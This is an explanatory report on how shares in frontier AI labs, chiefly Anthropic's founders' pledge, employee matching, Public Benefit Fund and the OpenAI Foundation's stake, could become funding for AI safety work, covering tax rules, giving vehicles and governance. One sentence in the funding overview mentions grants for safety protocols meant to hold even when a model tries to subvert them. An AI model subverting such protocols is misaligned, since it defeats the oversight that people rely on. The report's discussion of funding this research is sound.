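# Frontier-lab equity as a source of AI safety funding

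## How frontier-lab shares become money for AI safety

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Founders, employees, early investors and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI hold equity (shares, or rights to shares) in these companies. On paper, this equity is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its owners have promised much of it to charity, and some of what they give will probably pay for AI safety, meaning research, testing, policy work and training meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and the pledged portion is worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). By comparison,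 AI safety philanthropy totalled more than half a billion dollars in 2025.

### What AI safety philanthropy pays for

The labs pay their own safety researchers out of company budgets, while philanthropy supports people outside the companies. The largest philanthropic funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly spends the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

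Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives fairly representative examples of the work. Grants went to the makers of Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release, and to Epoch AI, which publishes data on computing power and AI progress. Redwood Research received money to design safety protocols that work even when a model tries to subvert them. Think tanks such as RAND studied how to secure AI chips and the files that contain a trained model. Other grants funded training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

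The sums have grown quickly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports both grants and describes encouraging grantees to budget more for computing and for salaries that can compete for top researchers.

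Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, maintains the best public count of total AI safety funding, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). As of 1 November 2026, its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million (72%). The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving is expected to supply $1 billion of that, which is more than double its 2025 spending but a smaller share of the total (54%).

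The 2026 figures are much less reliable than the 2025 ones. They include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which by November had not published a list of its safety-related grants. Without that row, Coefficient's share goes back up to 62%. The source for another $200 million is hiring materials that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, has since taken down.

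Even for 2025, the total depends on what counts as AI safety funding. Manifund counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and misses unpublished grants. Its figure for Coefficient Giving includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a model of future giving, uses a much lower baseline of $220 million for the entire field in 2025. That is less than Coefficient alone says it committed, so it can only be right under a very strict definition of safety work. An estimate of $500 million to $600 million is more defensible.

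AI safety funding depends on one household even more than Coefficient's share suggests. Moskovitz separately provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, recommended in its main 2026 round.

### The path of one share

Anthropic may promise an engineer equity as an option (a right to buy a share at a fixed price), a restricted stock unit (a commitment to deliver a share later) or the share itself. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's leaflet, warns that these forms look similar on paper but can differ in how they are taxed and when the holder can sell. The equity usually vests in instalments over several years, as long as the engineer stays. Until an instalment vests, the company controls it, and the engineer loses it by leaving. It then belongs to the engineer, and the company cannot ordinarily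 take it back.

While the company is private, there is hardly any market for the engineer's share. Its price comes from funding rounds, in which investors agree on a price for a limited number of shares. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares gives the headline valuation, which for Anthropic was $380 billion in February 2026. The next round can set a lower valuation. The engineer also can't sell without the board's consent. Anthropic warned in May that any transfer its board hasn't approved is void, as Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported.

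In a tender offer, the board approves a short period in which staff may choose to sell shares on terms the company has set. Less than two weeks after the February funding round, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Completed sales are final, and they leave the seller with cash whose value no longer depends on the company's performance and which can go to any cause immediately.

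A stock market listing, which companies rarely reverse, lets ordinary buyers purchase the shares. Most insiders, however, are bound by a lockup, an agreement with the banks running the offering to keep most of their shares for a set period. The template in *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, from Cooley, a law firm that advises on listings, sets this period at 180 days, with exceptions. Anthropic's lockup releases shares in stages, but Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until the lockup ends, our engineer bears the whole risk of a fall in the share price, and only the banks can waive the restriction early.

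A donor can back out of a public pledge to give shares. Anthropic's filing describes its founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Once a charity accepts the shares, it owns them, and the donor cannot take them back. US tax law gives donors a reason to donate shares instead of selling them and donating the cash, because a donor who has held the shares for more than a year generally owes no capital gains tax on their increase in value.

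Anthropic then adds its own shares through its employee match, in the form of non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Class N shares generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The lack of a vote therefore should not lower the price the charity receives.

The charity now decides when to sell the shares. Until it does, the amount it can grant in the future rises and falls with the lab's share price. After a sale, the charity no longer loses money if the price falls or gains any if it rises.

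The last step is the grant to the group doing the work, and that group must also agree to accept it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs.

Funders can cancel a grant until they pay it. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommendation after part of the money had gone out, and its donors did not pay the rest. Grantees almost never return money they have already received. The exception that people in the field remember followed the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when grantees of its charitable fund faced demands to return their grants because the money came from fraud. A fall in Anthropic's share price would not give anyone a similar claim.

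### Four places to put it

A donor can give directly to a working charity or through one of three intermediaries, and the choice determines how soon the money must move and who can see it. A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a sponsoring charity. A private foundation is the donor's own charity. A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary business entity that a donor can use for giving.

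| Vehicle | Duty to pay out | Public disclosure | Political use | Donor's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAF | None for the individual account | None for the individual account | No election campaigns | Advises; the sponsor owns the assets and decides |
| Private foundation | About 5% of assets a year | Names of grantees and larger contributors | No election campaigns; very little lobbying | Can run the board, within rules against self-dealing |
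| LLC | None | None, apart from what election and lobbying law requires | Campaigns and lobbying allowed | Full; the owner can take the money back |
| Direct gift to a charity | None needed; the money has arrived | Donor's name usually private | No election campaigns; limited lobbying | Only what the gift agreement reserves |

The DAF is the easy choice for employees, and Anthropic has partnered with providers such as Daffy. People have long disagreed about whether DAFs speed up giving or slow it down. Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) puts their average payout at 23.8% of assets, against roughly 8% for foundations. It also cites the economist James Andreoni and the law professor Ray Madoff, who argue that the DAF figure overstates how much reaches charities. Despite that average, almost 40% of DAFs pay out nothing in a given year, according to Ohio State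 News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds*. Outsiders cannot tell which ones because sponsors report only totals, as the Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* notes. An engineer could legally take the tax deduction in 2027 and make no grants for a decade.

A private foundation must pay out at least 5% of its assets each year. An average founder's pledge is worth $16 billion at the offer price, so a foundation holding that much would have to pay out about $800 million a year, more than the whole AI safety field received in 2025. None of it would have to go to AI safety, though, and the foundation could count money it moves into a donor-advised fund toward the 5%.

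An LLC suits a donor who wants to fund candidates, companies and charities from one place, but it has tax drawbacks. The chart of giving vehicles in Stanford PACS (2020) lists no exemption for an LLC's investment growth, and the owner gets no charitable deduction until money reaches a charity. Money in an LLC is also less committed than money in any other giving vehicle, because legally the owner has not yet made a gift.

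Some safety donors regard legislation as the best use of their money, but charitable vehicles cannot pay for election campaigns. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from December 2024, lists campaigns among the gaps that Coefficient Giving leaves to other donors because of this restriction. Individuals fill some of the gap. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians whom Transformer tracked.

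### Effective altruism and a small social world

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good per dollar. Its followers compare causes using evidence and estimates, and try to give distant strangers, and often animals, the same weight as people close by. That reasoning led many of them to support malaria nets and others to focus on the risks of advanced AI, years before most donors took those risks seriously.

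When AI safety was a tiny field, its donors, its researchers and many of the labs' early recruits came from the same small group. Open Philanthropy was funding safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his co-founder Jack Clark have publicly pledged to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Training programmes maintain these ties, since MATS, which Coefficient Giving supports, has alumni at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as at the nonprofits. Karnofsky has written that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community". Most of these details come from Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

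Ties to effective altruism (EA) are common among Anthropic's founders and early staff, who also hold a large part of the stock, although the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. These ties are much weaker evidence about the views of recent hires. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined, but Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November.

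### What people disagree about

There are roughly three views of the coming money. The first is that the field should welcome it and prepare, because safety work is short of funds and relies too heavily on one donor, and new donors would bring both money and independent judgement. The second is that the money will weaken scrutiny of the labs, because people whose wealth depends on a company will be slow to fund its critics, and groups that hope for their grants will soften what they say. The third is that the public, rather than private donors, should decide how to use a fortune earned from a technology that affects everyone.

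Much of the argument depends on five questions that evidence can at least narrow. The first is how much money will reach safety work, and when. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy, but AI safety is only one of the causes competing for it. The second is whether earlier technology fortunes went to the causes their owners chose. The third is what happens to safety budgets when the share price falls. TNW argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the labs' valuations. The fourth is whether the field can spend several times its present budget well, when Coefficient Giving already names staff time as its main constraint. The fifth is whether money from the labs' shares changes what safety groups are willing to say about the labs.

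## What Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged

Anthropic's founders and employees have made separate pledges. The founders' 80% pledge covers far more shares, but the employees' pledge has a written plan and will probably produce money sooner.

### The founders' 80%

The founders' pledge became widely known on 26 January 2026, when Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI, that all seven founders would donate 80% of their wealth. His reason was inequality rather than AI safety. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and reports his view that wealthy people have an obligation to help prevent it.

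In June, alongside an interview with Daniela Amodei, Fortune (2026) again described the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth. The wording narrowed in October, when Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files before listing its shares. According to Sataua, the S-1 says each founder has pledged to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes".

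For people whose fortune is almost entirely one company's stock, wealth and equity are nearly the same until they sell. The S-1 lists all seven founders as selling stockholders but leaves the number of shares blank. If a founder sold $500 million of stock at the listing and kept the cash, $400 million of it would still be promised to charity under the January wording. The October wording does not clearly cover the cash.

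The S-1 also calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). No charity could sue a founder who changed course, and a founder's heirs would have no duty to honor the pledge. The founders have set no timetable and named no recipients. Anthropic can be liable to investors for misleading statements in its S-1, so its lawyers had good reason not to overstate what the founders had promised. The filing is therefore strong evidence that the pledges exist and that nobody can enforce them.

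The pledge covers seven people but not Benjamin Mann, who is also often called a co-founder of Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Mann has worked there since the start, but the S-1 leaves him out of its definition of "co-founders" and does not disclose his stake. Anything he gives would add to the figures below.

Lichtenberg found that Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, which he no longer owns, into donor-advised funds. They were worth about $400 million at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026. If he counts them toward his 80% pledge, he has fulfilled a little over 2% of it. Another gift may follow soon, as Pollard reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one founder will donate to a government savings programme for children. The rest of the founders' stock will take longer,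 since their lockup can last until November 2027.

### How seven stakes become $112 billion

The S-1 lists each founder's holding as of 30 September 2026. The holdings are nearly equal, from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, and they add up to 1.686 billion. At the offer price of $83, these shares are worth $139.9 billion, and 80% of that is $111.9 billion.

The same method produces very different figures at other prices:

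| Basis for the valuation | All seven stakes | 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion each, cited in January 2026 | $26 billion | $21 billion |
| Private funding round, May and June 2026 ($58.90 a share) | $99 billion | $79 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 ($83) | $140 billion | $112 billion |
| Closing price, 23 November 2026 ($87.64) | $148 billion | $118 billion |

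The founders have pledged 80% throughout, and almost all of the growth since January comes from the company's valuation. The Forbes figure was already out of date when Fore cited it, because investors were discussing a price nearly twice as high.

The $112 billion figure is a little too precise. Each founder's share count includes about 2.2 million stock options, which the founder must pay an exercise price to turn into shares. The S-1's ownership table does not give that price, but even if it were as high as the offer price, subtracting it would lower the total by only about $1 billion. Daniela Amodei's count also includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her husband, who is not one of the seven founders.

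Two other uncertainties could matter more. The counts include shares that founders hold through trusts, and a founder may not be free to give away stock held for someone else. The counts also predate the offering, so they include any shares the founders sold in it. Neither problem changes the order of magnitude of the pledge, which covers about 1.35 billion shares, or 8% of the company.

### Giving away the shares and keeping the vote

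Anthropic's share structure mostly removes one reason for a founder to put off giving away stock, which is that the votes normally go with it.

An ordinary Class A share carries one vote. Just before the listing, Anthropic was due to issue a single Class F share to the Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own together. That share carries 50.1% of all votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many other shares exist. Anthropic states on the cover of the S-1 that the share has no economic value, so donating it would give a charity no money.

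The founders decide together how the Class F share votes. To remain a member of the Founder LLC, a founder must keep at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. For an average holding of 241 million shares, that is about 4.8 million, worth $422 million on 23 November. A founder could donate the other 98% and keep the same say. If all seven kept only the minimum, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

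If the founders kept their pledge to give away 80% of their money, they would retain all their formal power, because each would still have ten times the minimum required for it.

That power is limited because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the Class F share has no vote on those seats. But this limit may be weaker than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

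Dario Amodei has also kept votes on shares that now belong to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the S-1's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies, agreements that give him the votes of charitable shareholders. Proxies of this kind cover the 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds. The charities receive the money when they sell the shares, but Amodei votes them until then.

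### What the company adds to an employee's gift

Anthropic has offered to match employees' donations of equity since its early years, but its terms have become less generous. In its 2022 job advertisements, Anthropic offered three company shares for every share donated, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. By early 2025 the offer to new hires was one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant. The old terms seem to have closed to new hires at the end of 2024, and people who had joined under them kept them.

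The change makes a large difference to charities. Take two employees with 1,000 shares each, both of whom give as much as the company will match, at the closing price of 23 November:

| | Hired by the end of 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 500 shares | 250 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 1,500 shares | 250 shares |
| Charity receives | 2,000 shares | 500 shares |
| Value at $87.64 | $175,280 | $43,820 |

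With the match, the early hire can send charity twice as much stock as their whole grant contained, while the later hire can send half as much as theirs did. Early hires also tend to have much larger grants, because the company was worth far less when they joined and each dollar of pay bought more shares. Most of the match will therefore go to gifts from a fairly small group of long-serving staff.

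Nothing stops an employee from giving more than the cap, but the extra shares attract no match. Outside investors get no match at all.

The founders' pledge also appears to be outside the programme. Canelakes values it without a match, which seems right given how large a match would be. Matching half of the founders' holdings at three to one would take about 2.5 billion new shares, roughly 15% of the company, worth $210 billion at the offer price. An obligation that large would have dominated coverage of the S-1.

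About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme, according to Canelakes, or roughly 2,650 of the 5,300 employees at the listing. That number is a poor guide to how much they will give, because a recent hire who pledges a few hundred shares counts as much as an engineer who joined in 2021 and pledges half of a much larger holding.

### When a pledge becomes a gift

An employee's pledge becomes final in stages. If the employee leaves before some of the shares vest, that part of the pledge lapses.

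Once the shares vest, the employee could in principle keep them. American courts vary, but many will enforce a promise to a charity only if the charity gave something in return or relied on the promise. A charity that the employee has not yet chosen can do neither. Any firmer duty would have to come from the employee's agreement with Anthropic. The company filed its donation-matching document with the S-1 as one of 14 material contracts, so the programme is much more formal than the founders' statement of intent.

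The match gives employees a further reason to follow through. Pollard describes it as a match on gifts of equity, which suggests that the company donates its shares only when the employee does. If our early hire backed out, they would keep 500 shares and charity would lose 2,000, a large loss to someone who cares about the cause.

Donors cannot take back stock once they have transferred it to a donor-advised fund, but they have to wait until the lockup ends in spring 2027 to transfer most of it.

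### What employees have promised so far

The best public estimate of the total comes from TechCrunch, which published it on the day of the listing. Canelakes reports that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. Both figures assume a price of about $95 a share and leave out the founders. TechCrunch's headline total of $156 billion is larger because it also includes the company's own Public Benefit Fund.

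The match averages $2.30 for each dollar pledged, between the old rate of three to one and the new rate of one to one. If every pledged share qualifies for one of those rates, early hires pledged about $15 billion, nearly two thirds of the total, and later hires pledged about $8 billion. The early hires' pledges would then draw $45 billion of the $53 billion match, or 85%, and the later hires' pledges would draw the other $8 billion.

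Most of the 5,300 staff joined after 2024, so the total given depends heavily on the minority who joined earlier. If a few dozen of the largest early holders gave less than they pledged, the total would fall far out of proportion to their number. The average is nearly $9 million per participant, but hardly any participants are close to it.

At $95 a share, $23 billion is about 242 million shares. All of the employees together have therefore pledged roughly as much stock as a single founder owns. The match lifts their total to about 800 million shares, which is still well short of what the founders have promised:

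| | Shares | Value at $87.64 | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | 1.35 billion | $118 billion | Any founder can withdraw |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | $21 billion | Employees leave before vesting, or back out before the transfer |
| Anthropic's match | 558 million | $49 billion | Falls with the employees' gifts |

The estimate counts what people have pledged, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. It would be too low in one respect if new employees keep joining the programme. It does not estimate how much of the money will go to AI safety.

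### How the tax rules treat donated shares

Besides avoiding capital gains tax, a donor who has held shares for more than a year can deduct their full market value from taxable income, including the untaxed gain. An employee who bought shares for $1,000 and donates them when they are worth $43,820 can deduct $43,820.

Three limits apply in 2026, two of them new this year under the tax law that Congress passed in July 2025:

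- Gifts of appreciated stock to a public charity or a donor-advised fund can offset at most 30% of a year's income. The donor can carry the excess forward for five years. For a private foundation the limit is 20%.
- The first gifts each year, up to 0.5% of income, earn no deduction. Someone with an income of $1 million loses the deduction on the first $5,000.
- A deduction saves at most 35 cents per dollar, even for people who pay the top income tax rate of 37%.

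If our early hire paid almost nothing for the 500 shares, selling them would bring in $43,820 and trigger federal capital gains tax of up to 23.8%, leaving about $33,400. Donating them could save up to $15,300 in income tax. The gift would then leave the employee about $18,000 worse off than selling them would, and charity would receive $175,280. State taxes would usually reduce the cost of giving further.

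Later hires benefit less from these rules. When Anthropic delivers a share under a restricted stock unit, the employee pays income tax on its value that day, as if it were salary. Only growth after that date counts as a capital gain, so someone who received stock near today's price has little gain to shelter. The one-year holding period also starts at delivery. Shares delivered at the time of the listing will not qualify for the full deduction until late November 2027, and an employee who donates them earlier cannot deduct any increase since delivery.

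Employees with options must exercise them before they have shares to donate. They cannot claim a tax deduction for the matching shares, because the company donates those.

Employees get no tax deduction for a pledge until they transfer the shares, and the deduction then applies to the year of the transfer. This gives them a reason to donate in the same year that they sell other stock, which for many will be 2027, because their income will be high and the 30% limit will allow the largest deduction.

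For the founders, the 30% limit makes most of the deduction worthless. Deducting an average founder's entire $16 billion pledge would take $53 billion of income, but the 20% that the founder keeps is worth only $4 billion. Selling all of that 20% would allow a deduction of about $1.2 billion. Avoiding capital gains tax on the donated shares is worth more, up to $3.8 billion, and gifts to charity also escape the 40% federal estate tax. These savings reduce the cost of the pledge but don't make it profitable, because a founder who sold the pledged shares and paid the tax would still have about $12 billion left.

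The listing opened up a larger tax deduction for giving shares to a private foundation. Donors to these foundations can deduct the market price of publicly traded stock, but generally only the original cost of private-company stock. Shares still under a lockup may not qualify for the larger deduction, so a founder who wants to endow a foundation has another reason to wait until the restrictions end.

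### Who pays for the match

Anthropic pays for the match in stock, not cash. Before the listing, it reported a non-cash expense to prospective investors. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes this expense as a glimpse of both the wealth about to reach nonprofits and the cost to shareholders. Under US accounting rules, a company records a donation when it makes the gift or promises it unconditionally, so the expense suggests that Anthropic had already given, or unconditionally promised, part of the match.

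Existing shareholders, including employees who donate nothing, bear the cost through dilution, because each new share makes every other share a slightly smaller part of the company. TechCrunch's $53 billion amounts to about 558 million shares. Adding them to the roughly 16.9 billion that Lichtenberg derives from the S-1 would shrink everyone else's portion by about 3.2%. An investor with $1 million of stock would lose about $32,000. The founders own a tenth of the company, so they would lose about $5 billion, on top of their own pledge.

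This is the upper end of the cost if the 16.9 billion already includes some of the matching shares. Investors who bought at the listing probably bear little of it, because the S-1 disclosed the programme and they could offer a lower price. The cost would then fall mainly on people who held shares before November.

Taxpayers contribute too. The two employees' gifts divide up as follows, if both donors get the largest federal deduction, the early hire's shares cost almost nothing and the later hire received stock near today's price:

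| Who pays | Early hire gives 500 shares | Later hire gives 250 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shareholders | $131,460 | $21,910 |
| US Treasury | $25,766 | $7,669 |
| The employee | $18,054 | $14,241 |
| Charity receives | $175,280 | $43,820 |

The early hire pays about 10% of what the charity receives, and the later hire about a third. A very large holder pays somewhat more, because the 30% limit leaves part of the deduction unused. Anthropic may also be able to deduct some of its matching gifts, which would shift a little of the shareholders' cost to the Treasury. Federal law generally limits a company's charitable deductions to 10% of its taxable income, however.

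## The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation

Two institutions also hold large blocks of frontier-lab shares for public purposes. Anthropic has committed 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion in shares and share rights at the end of 2025. Either sum is far larger than everything donors have ever spent on AI safety, but no law requires either institution to spend any of it on AI safety.

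### A fund that the company owns

Anthropic announced the Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its listing. The company has committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Based on a count of roughly 16.9 billion shares, that is about 847 million shares, more than four times what an average founder has pledged. They were worth $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November.

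Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, placed the announcement in the context of the coming listing and the public's increasingly negative reaction to AI. A company in that position benefits from looking generous, so the pledge's terms are better evidence of its intentions than the headline.

The Fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic preferred this form to a charity because it lets the Fund switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, though the company can still lobby with its other money.

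Because Anthropic owns the LLC, putting shares into it does not dilute other stockholders. The Fund dilutes them only when it sells the shares or gives them away, since outsiders then own more of the company. If the Fund parted with all 847 million shares, an investor with $1 million of stock would lose up to $50,000. While the Fund still holds shares, the board could in principle close the LLC and take them back, unless the terms that stockholders approve prevent it.

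The approval itself should not be much of an obstacle, because the founders' Class F share would give them 50.1% of the general vote after the listing.

### How the Fund could grow

For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the Fund. If the baseline is the offer price of $83, the board could first do this at $124.50 a share, 42% above the close on 23 November. The extra 2% would be about 339 million shares, worth $42 billion at that price. The Fund would then hold about $148 billion, more than double its value at the offer price.

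The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the last private round's price of $58.90, a 50% rise is $88.35. That is less than 1% above the close on 23 November, so the company could pass the first step in an ordinary day's trading.

Later steps depend on how Anthropic measures each rise. The second step comes at $166 if Anthropic measures every rise from $83, or at $186.75 if it measures each rise from the previous step. A doubling of Anthropic's value would therefore allow two additions under the first reading but only one under the second.

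The board can also decline to add anything. A higher share price does not entitle the Fund to more stock, and each addition would further dilute the other stockholders. Anthropic's board may be more willing than most to approve additions, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors.

### What the Fund is meant to pay for

Anthropic plans to keep its own research on safety and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) inside the company, on the grounds that this work has commercial as well as public value. It treats its biomedical research and its discounts for nonprofits the same way. Spending on in-house safety research does not fund outside safety groups.

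Anthropic gives the labour market as an example of what the Fund could address. AI could create enormous wealth while making many people's jobs less secure. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, and it wants the Fund to be able to try bolder approaches. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Business Journal, lists the intended beneficiaries as nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact.

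Direct payments could use up the whole Fund. Its $74 billion would give everyone in the United States a little over $200, which would change few lives, or give a million workers who had lost their jobs $74,000 each.

Outside safety groups could still qualify as nonprofits. But Anthropic has not named their work as a purpose of the Fund, and it has less reason to look for safety research elsewhere because it has decided to house that research in the company. Some groups, such as METR, would probably refuse a grant because money from an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns is money from an AI company.

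Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the Fund or who would receive its support. The company also did not commit to a minimum annual payout. The Fund would work much like a foundation if it had independent trustees and a fixed payout, but it is otherwise a corporate giving budget held in stock.

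### The claim that a fifth of Anthropic is for the public good

Anthropic also announced that, together with the earlier pledges and the employee match, "roughly 20% of Anthropic shares will be dedicated to the public good". Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out that only the Fund's 5% was new. The parts add up as follows:

| Channel | Shares | Part of the company | Who controls the shares |
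|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | Anthropic |
| Founders' 80% pledge | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | Almost all still with the founders |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | 1.4% | Mostly employees, until the lockup ends |
| Anthropic's match | 558 million | 3.3% | Anthropic, until employees give |
| Total | 3.0 billion | 17.7% | |

The total falls about 390 million shares short of 20%. The two employee rows are based on TechCrunch's estimate, which may be too low, or Anthropic may be counting past gifts as well. The company may also have used a smaller share count. Three billion shares is 20% of 15 billion, which might be the share count without stock options and unvested stock. The 20% figure is reasonable as a rounded number.

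The word "dedicated" overstates the commitment, because the owners of most of these shares could still keep them. The largest publicly known completed gift is Dario Amodei's 4.6 million shares, which is 0.03% of the company.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025, OpenAI finished a recapitalisation, which changed its ownership structure. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the corporation's shares.

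*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies a price of $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. This is a firmer promise than Anthropic's to its Fund, because the recapitalisation grants the extra shares without requiring a decision by OpenAI's board.

The latest official figures come from the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing for 2025, as reported by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). On 31 December 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

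OpenAI's valuation has risen since then, so the stake is probably worth more now. Each $100 billion increase in valuation adds about $26 billion to the stake, minus any dilution from new investors. The share rights are less certain than the shares because they depend on the milestone.

Almost none of this wealth is cash. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, so to make large grants it must sell shares, borrow against them or receive money from the company.

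The Foundation also controls OpenAI because it appoints the company's board. A 26% stake would not normally allow this, so the power must come from special rights. The two boards have almost the same directors, and Bret Taylor chairs both.

### What the Foundation has promised and granted

With the recapitalisation, the Foundation committed $25 billion, about 15% of its assets at the end of 2025, to health and what it calls AI resilience. It did not set a timetable (The Hill, *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*).

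In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation was expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take more than 25 years, because spending on jobs and communities does not count towards it.

The Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of it, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations in December, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. AI safety therefore received almost nothing from the Foundation that year, while Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million.

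The programmes announced in 2026 are larger, and three of them are medical. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, reports $100 million for using AI against Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on "economic futures". Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced grants for open scientific datasets, including one to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. The evidence for a hepatitis C programme is weaker because it comes from Granted's *A $100 Million Bet That the Discovery Was Never the Problem* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells services to grant seekers.

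Community groups have received smaller sums. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The Foundation has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a programme to help cities improve public services with AI.

| Programme | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first round | From December 2025 | $50 million |
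| AI for Alzheimer's | April 2026 | $100 million |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | May 2026 | $250 million |
| AI resilience | June 2026 | More than $130 million |
| Hepatitis C | August 2026 | $100 million |
| Public Data for Health | September 2026 | More than $125 million |
| People-First AI Fund, second round | October 2026 | $50 million |
| City services | October 2026 | $50 million, jointly with Rockefeller |

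Excluding the grants from 2025 and the joint programme, these total about $765 million, of which 43% is for medicine, a third for jobs and 17% for AI resilience.

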